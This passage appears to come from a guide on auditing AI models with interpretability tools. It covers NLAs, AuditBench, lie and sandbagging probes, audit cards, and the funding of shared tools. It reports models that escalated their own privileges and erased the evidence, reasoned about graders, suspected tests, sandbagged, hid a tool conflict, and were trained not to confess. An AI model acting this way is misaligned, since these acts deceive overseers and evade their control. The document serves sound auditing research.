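- The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the reward-model idea behind them. An auditor without that earlier research might have to train several.
- Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers had widened the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the old rules gave too little. That seems fair, but together with the change of auditor it means nobody should compare the 12% to 15% with the 13% from 2025.
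- NLAs helped agents explain the habits and made no significant difference to how many habits they found.

When agents could search the data from every stage of training, an NLA still raised their success rate. When they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA was almost a distraction. Unexpectedly, agents with less data did better, because those given data from the later stages assumed the fault had started there and spent most of their time searching there.

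Anthropic now uses NLAs on models whose faults nobody planted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

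These cases have no known correct answers, so researchers have to check them indirectly. To test whether NLAs detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic and steered the model towards or away from suspicion. The NLA readings generally moved in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, which is a narrower claim than that the model believes it is being tested. The readings can also understate suspicion. On a blackmail test, the NLA flagged suspicion less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

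NLAs, like dictionaries, may fit a customised model less well than the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on 12 modified models, each trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", but never say it. Without retraining, the NLAs named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. This is encouraging because training a new NLA for each modified model would cost more than the audit itself. However, the test was easy in one respect, because an NLA might guess the word from the hints.

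### AuditBench

A tool that works on one planted objective may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. These included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming problems by writing code that passed only the visible tests.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on chat transcripts that showed it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that revealed nothing or KTO, which also penalised answers that confessed. The KTO models were harder to audit.

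The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real audit report with nine false accusations and one true one would be hard to act on. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

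The extra tools include prefilling, where the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue; text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format; and user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. For the batch versions of these tools, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all.

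| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the leading tools uses activations. The white-box tools did help with some models, and how much they helped depended on the training.

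| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Text completion, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | SFT | About the same as chat alone, near 34% | Modest gain |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

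The rates above 80% probably overstate how well text completion works, because a model that learned a behaviour from documents tends to reproduce similar documents when asked to continue raw text. The overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained with transcripts. Real faults may not come from documents that describe them so plainly.

The dictionary's best case involved models that argued against AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. On the version trained with documents and SFT, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the dictionary, it followed up features for AI governance and criticism of government, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with batches of prefilled answers. In another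 case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped, but user sampling in batches exposed the behaviour almost every time because the model kept generating users who worked at Anthropic.

AuditBench is a better test of ready-made dictionaries than of dictionaries in general. The agent used Goodfire's published dictionary, which describes the original Llama and may lack features for what later training added. The agent also couldn't choose what to examine with the dictionary tool, which returned features from 50 fixed prompts, whereas the batch tools generated new prompts from the agent's hints. An auditor who could run a dictionary on a suspicious conversation might get more from it. Still, most outside auditors will start with a public dictionary and a modified model, so the result is relevant to them.

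Anyone quoting AuditBench results should check which version they come from. In the first version, an error in the KTO data taught many of the models trained on it to add an invented user message after their answer. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment.

### Lies, fairness and swapped answers

In AuditBench, an agent has to find a fault without knowing in advance what it is. Goyal and colleagues instead chose three specific questions and measured how well they could answer each one using a probe, with different amounts of access, data and computing power.

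The lie detection experiments used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, sometimes with internal data, but never the instruction.

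The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply)

A probe that guesses gets 0.5 and one that ranks every lie above every honest reply gets 1.

With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With 100 transcripts and activations from the layer closest to the output, they averaged 0.92, so that one layer helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, so in this test a developer could have provided nearly all the benefit by releasing activations from one layer.

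Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept improving the scores and where more data could make up for missing activations. An access rule based on Gemma alone would have underestimated what an auditor of Mistral needs.

A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose an auditor sets a probe's threshold so that it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 1 reply in 100 is a lie, the probe flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies among 10,000 replies, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

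The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new test, models gave a different answer from their usual one when a user stated a harmful purpose. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing on these lies. More training data often made the transfer slightly worse, especially beyond about 560 transcripts, and more access also made it worse for some lies.

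Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which affects the activations even though the text isn't part of the probe's input. If so, a probe that scores 0.99 may be of little use on a model that lies without being told to. The auditor has to collect examples of the kind of lie being audited and test the probe on some that weren't used to train it.

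The fairness results are almost the opposite. The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, so the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

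In the remaining task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final prediction did no better than chance, no matter how much data they had. Adding the raw score, the last hidden layer and the first hidden layer brought the average AUROC to about 0.69. The first hidden layer helped in this task but not in lie detection, presumably because it keeps more information about the input. About 100 queries per model gave most of the benefit.

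The fairness and swapped-answer tests used tiny models, so their numbers won't transfer to a chatbot. The lie-detection results are more relevant, but the plots comparing access, data and computing power show the best of 64 runs, so typical results would be somewhat worse.

### Models that hide what they can do

Some audits ask whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a project led by the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues gave auditors five modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They correctly identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

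Probes did better than reading transcripts and detected deception in one of the sandbaggers. But they also flagged harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. In the second phase, the auditors could train the models, and a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something.

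Models that don't try to hide a fault are much easier to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. The test was small and provides little evidence about whether these methods would catch a saboteur that hides.

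### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from differences in what they test. Outputs contain nearly everything needed to measure a fairness gap, but they may never reveal a motive. Black-box methods can still find a motive if the model writes it down. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted race, gender and age biases in a set of models and had an agent look for them. The agent's black-box success correlated strongly (0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with how often each model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. An auditor could check early how often a model's reasoning mentions a few known faults. If it usually does, examining activations is less urgent.

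Nearly all of these experiments use planted faults so that researchers know the right answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with the training method and may not carry over to faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make planted behaviours unusually easy to find. If so, failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to predict a model's yes-or-no decisions from ten examples, argues that a method that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

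That argument is less convincing for dictionaries. A planted fault is added after the dictionary has been trained on the original model, so the dictionary may have no feature for it, whereas a natural fault would already have affected the activations the dictionary learned from. Planted faults could therefore make dictionaries look worse than they are, and a fair test would need a dictionary trained on the faulty model. This can't fully explain dictionaries' poor results, though, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one specifically for their experiment and it still failed.

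The auditor's skill matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often saw evidence but still didn't reach the right answer. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion but no batches, it never used the tool. On the model that cheated at programming, the dictionary showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A programmer might well have recognised the clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

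Extra tools can also make an agent worse at auditing. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. Petri's conversations helped the agent spot models that gave in to users who were wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37, because the agent relied on Petri's ideas and asked fewer questions of its own.

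The agents in these experiments are already dated, and better ones would probably narrow this gap. It is harder to predict which tools would gain most. A stronger agent might finally make good use of dictionary features, or might write such good prompts that it rarely needs them.

### Matching the question to the access and the tool

An auditor should decide what to look for before negotiating access, because the smallest useful request depends on the goal. To find an unknown fault, prefilling and raw text completion are the best additions to ordinary chat. Many commercial services don't offer them, but a developer can provide both without revealing any activations. To detect a known kind of lie, activations from one late layer are more useful than a large number of extra transcripts. To test for hidden abilities, the auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model, which the AL2 level of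 access includes.

The guide lists the least access that seems likely to produce a useful answer. An artifact in the fourth column provides only leads unless the auditor has tested it on known examples from the same model.

| Audit question | Least access | Where to start | Artifact to add | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do average results differ between groups? | Black-box | Many matched queries | Usually none | Goyal and colleagues, on small classifiers |
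| Does the model have an unknown bad habit? | Black-box, with prefilling and text completion | Large batches of varied prompts | Activation oracle or dictionary | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Is the model telling a known kind of lie? | Grey-box, with one late layer | A few hundred labelled examples of that lie | Probe | Goyal and colleagues |
| Does the model lie in unfamiliar situations? | Grey-box, with one late layer | New examples from each situation | Several probes, each tested on lies it hasn't seen | Goyal and colleagues |
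| Is the developer swapping the model's answers? | Grey-box, with raw scores and preferably early and late layers | About 100 queries | Probe | Goyal and colleagues, on small classifiers |
| What caused an odd behaviour? | Outside-the-box, with training data | A search of every training stage, including the earliest | NLA made from the same model, especially if the data is unavailable | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
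| Does the model suspect a test without mentioning it? | Grey-box, with activations and the developer's NLA | Realistic and artificial versions of the same test | NLA | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to fine-tune | Training on a few correct answers | Probe, as a second opinion | Taylor and colleagues |

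## Citing interpretability findings in an audit report

A reading from a dictionary or probe becomes evidence once someone other than the auditor can check it. A sentence such as "the deception feature was active" will persuade many readers but gives them almost nothing to check. They don't know which dictionary the feature came from, whether it is also active on harmless text, or whether it affected the model's answer.

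### What happened when a model cited internal evidence

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how internal evidence changes an audit report. The auditor was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies, it had to report who must do what, quote the passage, and cite any supplied evidence that directly supported a finding. Yoo ran every passage under ten evidence conditions, which produced 600 reports.

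The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included active features from the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the model's provisional word predictions at intermediate layers, and the effects of steering. The surface evidence came from the passage alone, mainly the sentences with the most policy terms, such as "risk" and "compliance".

Five human reviewers wrote reference answers without seeing the reports, then scored 240 reports from four of the conditions on a five-point scale. Grounding measures how well a report ties its main claims to the passage. A lower score is better for misuse of evidence.

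| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

When Qwen received internal evidence instead of surface evidence, citations rose from 3.87 to 10.13 per report, but the grounding score fell by more than a point. Correctness hardly changed, because Qwen still had the passage. It cited 93% of the dictionary entries it received but only 3% of the steering entries, presumably because a label such as "transparency" is easy to use in a sentence about policy.

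Yoo also gave Qwen internal evidence from a different passage without telling it that the passage was different. Qwen still cited an average of 9.65 items per report. The reviewers gave all 60 of these reports the worst score for misuse, yet they rated 39 of them as largely correct. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Someone who checked only the conclusions would have accepted most of these reports.

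Surface and internal evidence together produced the most useful reports. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, contains both a duty of confidentiality for inspectors and a right to complain. Qwen's report covered mainly confidentiality when it was based on internal evidence alone, but covered both subjects when surface evidence was added. The overall gain was small, however, with usefulness improving for 17 passages, staying the same for 40 and falling for 3. The combined package also averaged about 23 items, compared with 3 for surface evidence, so the extra material may have helped for reasons unrelated to Gemma's internals.

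The experiment has other limits. Both models are small, and a stronger model or a human auditor might have rejected the irrelevant evidence. The task also favoured surface evidence, because the answers were in the passage and Gemma's activations added little information. In an audit for a hidden motive, activations could be the main evidence. When Yoo compared reviewers on 20 of the passages, they agreed closely about misuse but much less about correctness, so the small differences in correctness mean little. The results give auditors good reason to check internal citations, but they don't justify leaving them out.

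### Turning a reading into evidence

Suppose a lender's chatbot runs on Gemma 3, and an auditor finds that a feature labelled "concealing information" is active when the chatbot answers questions about fees. The report should first identify the artifact. Yoo's dictionary entries are a good example to follow, since each records the model, dictionary release, layer, feature number, most active token and a caveat. The auditor should add the exact file versions, and who or what wrote the label and when. For an NLA, the report should also give the training checkpoint, because *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* finds that long training can lower some auditing scores after an early improvement.

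Next, the report should show the activations for the fee answers and for similar answers about other subjects, and state how many features the auditor searched. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that a search through thousands of features produces many matches by chance. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and the auditor accepts a 1% risk of a false match for each, about 164 could match by chance. The auditor should therefore confirm the chosen feature on new conversations.

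The counting rule matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues record that Claude suspected a test if the NLA description for any one of 50 sampled tokens suggests it, a rule they acknowledge is arbitrary. If 1% of descriptions wrongly suggested suspicion, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 39% of harmless conversations. They checked for this by running the same measurement on 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged two. An auditor should publish a similar baseline.

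The feature may also respond to particular words instead of the concept in its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They took the top 100 in each of 22 set-ups and inserted a few of the words each feature responds to most strongly into the ordinary text. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features. A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the others, and none of those features passed. The test was strict, so a feature that failed could still be a useful clue. In the fee example, the auditor could put words such as "undisclosed" into harmless sentences and see whether the feature responds.

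The auditor should then change the feature and see whether the chatbot's answers change. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a formula that leaves the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here x is the activation, D the decoder and z the feature scores, and z′ is z with one score changed. Replacing x with the dictionary's reconstruction would add reconstruction error, which alone might change the answer.

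An experiment that edits a description also needs a control. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and turned the difference between the two versions into a steering direction. Steering in this direction produced more odd numbers than steering in a random one, so the effect wasn't simply due to disturbing the model.

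Even a controlled edit shows only that a feature can change the behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. Conversely, removing a feature the model does use may have no effect if another part of the model does the same job.

The result may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Yoo ran a separate test on Gemma, copying activations from an original prompt into an altered one to see how much of the model's preference for the right answer returned:

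R = (m_patched − m_altered) / (m_original − m_altered)

Each m is the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. R is 0 if none of the preference for the right answer returns and 1 if all of it does. When the question was how strongly a rule binds someone, R reached about 0.20 at layer 7 and 0.14 at layer 8, and both layers passed Yoo's test against random locations. No layer passed when the prompt was worded differently. An auditor should repeat an edit with several wordings before reporting a cause.

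Yoo's test with the wrong passage is easy to adapt as a shuffled control. A colleague prepares one set of readings from the fee conversations and another from unrelated conversations. The person or model drafting the report writes findings from each set without knowing which is which. If the drafter accuses the chatbot of concealment in both drafts, the readings didn't support the accusation.

The auditor should also confirm the finding by a second method. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

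A good reconstruction score for an NLA doesn't count as a second method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

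Auditors should claim only what their completed tests support. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label supported only by selected examples as weak evidence of a feature's meaning. Correct predictions on new examples are moderate evidence, and tests against similar features and difficult counterexamples are stronger. An auditor who has only compared activations can report that the feature was more active in answers about fees, but not that the chatbot knowingly concealed the fees.

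### Stating the access received in an audit card

Readers also need to know what the auditor could have found. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard format for this information, either as a separate document or as part of the main report. An audit card covers six subjects, and for each one the auditor explains the choices, assumptions and limitations:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
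- what they evaluated, and what would make the results out of date
- how they evaluated it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the developer or client chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

For an interpretability audit, the access entry should record which layers the auditor could read, whether they could change activations, and who made the tools. It should also record how close the tested model was to the released one. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it examines versions as close as possible to the planned release, including their tools and reasoning settings.

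Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only 7 described the auditors' access and resources, and none said what would make its results out of date. That omission is serious for interpretability findings because further training can make a dictionary fit a model less well. Of 21 governance frameworks, only 2 required or recommended reporting access. An audit card takes time to write, however, and readers can't easily verify what it says.

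METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of this kind of disclosure, although it isn't an audit card. Anthropic had argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which included interpretability work, found no evidence of dangerous goals. METR agreed but was uncertain whether the assessment would have caught a model hiding such goals, partly because the model might recognise tests.

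METR lists the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions as the material it received. It lists no activations or interpretability tools, so readers can tell that METR assessed Anthropic's account of the interpretability work without repeating the work itself. METR also discloses that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, that Anthropic could veto publication, and that it reworded one minor point during Anthropic's review.

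### What readers can repeat

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to share enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. Whether others can repeat an interpretability evaluation depends heavily on how the publisher released the tool.

| What a reader may want to check | Ma and colleagues, using public dictionaries | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using a private NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 |
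|---|---|---|
| The original readings | Can recompute them | Can read the published excerpts |
| Readings on new text | Can compute them | Cannot |
| The effect of an edit | Can test it | Cannot |
| Agreement with a second method | Can try any method | Can read Anthropic's checks |
| The model's behaviour | Can run the same model | Can try the public service, if Anthropic still offers the model |

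Ma and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 and another published dictionary, and they released their code. Each set-up took about three hours on one graphics processor. A reader who thinks the test was too strict can relax it and rerun it on the same features. Because Gemma Scope 2 has a Creative Commons licence, an auditor can attach the dictionary file to the report in case the publisher later moves or replaces it. With a gated release, readers would first have to apply for access.

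A reader of the Claude findings can't do any of this. For the rigged tool, Anthropic also withheld the system prompt, so outsiders can't recreate the full conversation. Even the behaviour may be hard to reproduce, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their experiment with odd and even numbers doesn't appear to work through Anthropic's public service because it depends on particular sampling settings.

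Anthropic released NLAs for open models, and others have since tested them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a study by Anurin that found the released NLAs mostly summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) trained NLAs for three families of open models and found that unsupported details increased during training, whereas Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for its Claude NLAs. Differences in the models, training or counting method could explain this, but nobody outside Anthropic can check by running Chen's test on the Claude NLAs.

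An auditor who relies on a developer's private tool can make the finding easier to check by including the full prompts, the readings and the results of the controls in the report, as far as the contract allows. The auditor can also ask the developer to run the tool on prompts from a second auditor. If the developer's staff ran the tool and the auditor only saw the results, the report should attribute the finding to the developer.

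## Paying for shared tools and treating them as public goods

Readers can repeat a finding from a public dictionary only while someone maintains the file, its labels and the software that runs it. Maintenance costs money, and the auditors who benefit have little reason to pay for work that others will use for free. The economic theory of public goods explains this problem, though it fits some interpretability artifacts much better than others.

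### Which artifacts are public goods

Economists call a good rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and partners in several countries, sorts goods by these two properties. A private good has both, and a public good has neither. Academic journals are club goods, because publishers can exclude readers but reading doesn't use up an article. Ocean fish stocks are common goods, because each catch leaves fewer fish and nobody can easily keep boats away.

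| Item | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude people? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary that anyone can download under an open licence | No | Not once copies circulate | Public good |
| Dictionary available only on application | No | Yes | Club good |
| Website that runs models for any visitor, such as Neuronpedia | Yes, when it is busy | It could, but stays open | Common good |
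| Computing time on NDIF | Yes | Yes | Private good, though free |
| Dictionary for a closed model, on the developer's machines | The file, no; computing and staff time, yes | Yes | Club good |

NDIF, the publicly funded US service that runs open models for researchers, is free but still fails both tests for a public good. A chip running one person's experiment can't run another's at the same moment. NDIF's *The Fabric* also limits the publicly funded computing to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A commercial audit firm may not qualify, and a European regulator would need a US collaborator. NNsight, the software behind the service, is available worldwide to people with their own hardware.

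A downloadable dictionary or probe can lose value through use, even though copying doesn't degrade it. If a developer trains a model until a published probe no longer flags it, the probe becomes less informative for every auditor. *Closed-Source Evaluations*, an online essay, argues that evaluators should keep some of their tools private, on the bet that monitoring evaluators would be easier than building interpretability tools that still work after developers have optimised against them. The risk of such optimisation is a good reason for auditors to keep their own probes and test examples secret, but a weaker reason to withhold general dictionaries, because a developer can train its own dictionary and optimise against that.

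### What markets are likely to underprovide

Suppose a set of dictionaries for a new open model would cost $50,000 and would save each of 40 audit firms $5,000. The firms would save $200,000 in total, but none would spend $50,000 to save $5,000, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay. Blomquist and colleagues expect this free-rider problem to hold back AI safety work in general, because one company bears the cost and everyone shares the benefit. Watney similarly argued in testimony to Congress that interpretability has fallen behind what models can do because of market failures.

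Sometimes one party gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea, from the economist Mancur Olson, to powerful states, but it fits Google and Alibaba too. Alibaba's Qwen team used its dictionaries to repair its own models, so it had a reason to train them whether or not outsiders wanted them. But the supply then follows the company's interests. Google gave dictionaries a lower priority, and Gemma 4 now depends on individuals for them.

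The computing for a modest dictionary is cheap. The one-layer dictionary described earlier, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would need about 72 chip-hours, or $216 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Training it on 40 billion tokens would cost about $17,000. A set on Google's scale costs far more, but a shortage of dictionaries for one middle layer is probably due more to limits on people's time than to computing costs.

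Making a dictionary usable takes more work after it has been trained. For Gemma Scope, a large company paid for the training, and donors then paid for this further work. Decode Research applied through Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, for money to compute 40 million feature pages and their labels. It had already made about a fifth of them. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it.

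Upkeep is harder to fund because it produces nothing new to announce. Manifund lists $13,000 in "bridge funding" for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, and $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode Research projects. Neither sum would pay an engineer for long, yet the software needs continual updates because new models keep coming out with components that older versions don't support.

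A tool's maker may also not want independent checks. A company that sells access to a dictionary has little reason to pay for a study that might show a simpler method works better. *Position* (2026), which argues that behavioural tests can't verify the safety claims governments now ask for, cites several such studies. One of them, AxBench, by Stanford researchers, reports that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering.

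Charitable money has paid for some of this checking. Adam Karvonen and colleagues produced *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for dictionaries, in a research training programme with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and computing from the cloud company Lambda. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) notes that the field still has no standard system for auditing its experiments, and describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. It proposes guidelines that researchers would develop by continuously reviewing each other's work, for which the reviewers would need pay or at least time.

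### Who pays now

The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF. It announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University, which leads the project. HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, last modified in August 2025, shows $6,191,643 and an end date of 30 April 2028. The difference is probably due to timing, since the record counts only money committed so far, and that total had already risen from $1,609,400.

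Over four years, $9 million is $2.25 million a year. This covers hosting, software and a national training programme, but it probably understates the full cost because NDIF runs on a computing cluster that NSF also supports. Sharing saves a lot of money with large models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) explains that a model with a trillion parameters needs several terabytes of GPU memory, which few university groups could afford. NDIF can keep one copy loaded while many people send it jobs, some of which last a fraction of a second.

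Neuronpedia depends on donors. Its founder, Johnny Lin, estimated in Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* that a year's work would cost $250,000. Servers and databases made up only $3,000 to $5,000 a month, and most of the rest was for taxes, contractors and Lin's living costs. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming. By 9 February 2024 the money had run out, and Lin paid for the site personally until the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, gave it a grant.

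Those figures date from when the site mainly served GPT-2 Small, which can run without a graphics processor. The site now covers 40 models, so its costs are presumably much higher. Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, but its front page doesn't give the amounts.

Open Philanthropy also supported *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which published transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B using computing from the company CoreWeave. The foundation has therefore supported the training of new tools, the main site that hosts them and one of the main benchmarks for testing them. If its priorities changed, all three could lose funding at once.

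Private investors have put in far more. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million Series B funding round in 2026 that valued the company at $1.25 billion. NSF's grant for NDIF is 6% of that round. Goodfire plans to keep doing basic research, some of which may help auditors, but investors will expect the company to earn money from customers. The announcement emphasises designing models and making scientific discoveries, such as new biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, and doesn't mention outside audits.

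### When a funder is also audited

Anthropic helps pay for Neuronpedia and is also one of the developers that outside auditors examine. It has a stake in Goodfire too. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Even without asking for anything, a developer with these connections could influence which tools get built, which ones a site promotes and whether anyone publishes unwelcome test results.

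There is no clear sign that Anthropic's funding has influenced what Neuronpedia hosts or features. Five of the nine releases it features most prominently come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but Anthropic has published several of the most popular recent methods, so a site without its money might well make the same choices. Neuronpedia also hosts the dictionaries from AxBench, which found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering models. Most of what the site offers concerns open models from other developers, which further limits the conflict of interest.

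The conflict of interest would matter more if an audit firm hired Goodfire to examine Claude. The audit firm should then disclose in its audit card that Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and ideally have someone without that connection repeat the main tests.

Developers have the most money to give, so refusing it altogether would forgo a lot of funding. IFP, a US think tank, says that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, and that philanthropies are asking IFP for ideas about where such money should go. Even a tiny share would greatly increase the budgets of the public tools. Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers choose the projects, publish every contribution and limit the share that any one company provides. No single developer could then end a project by withdrawing, though the pressure to please donors would remain.

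### When a company closes a service

A hosted tool can disappear quickly. Goodfire launched its Ember API in December 2024, saying it was making interpretability work "accessible to the broader community". Early users included Apollo Research. Goodfire deprecated the API about 14 months after launch and now says it works "deeply and selectively" with a few partners. In economic terms, Goodfire replaced a service that most people could join with a much smaller club.

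The dictionaries are still available because Goodfire had published them as files. Auditors can still compute which features are active, but they can't repeat a test that relied on Ember's own functions. One of these was Auto Steer, which chose features and steering strengths from a short description. An auditor who had built a routine around the API would have to rebuild it with other software.

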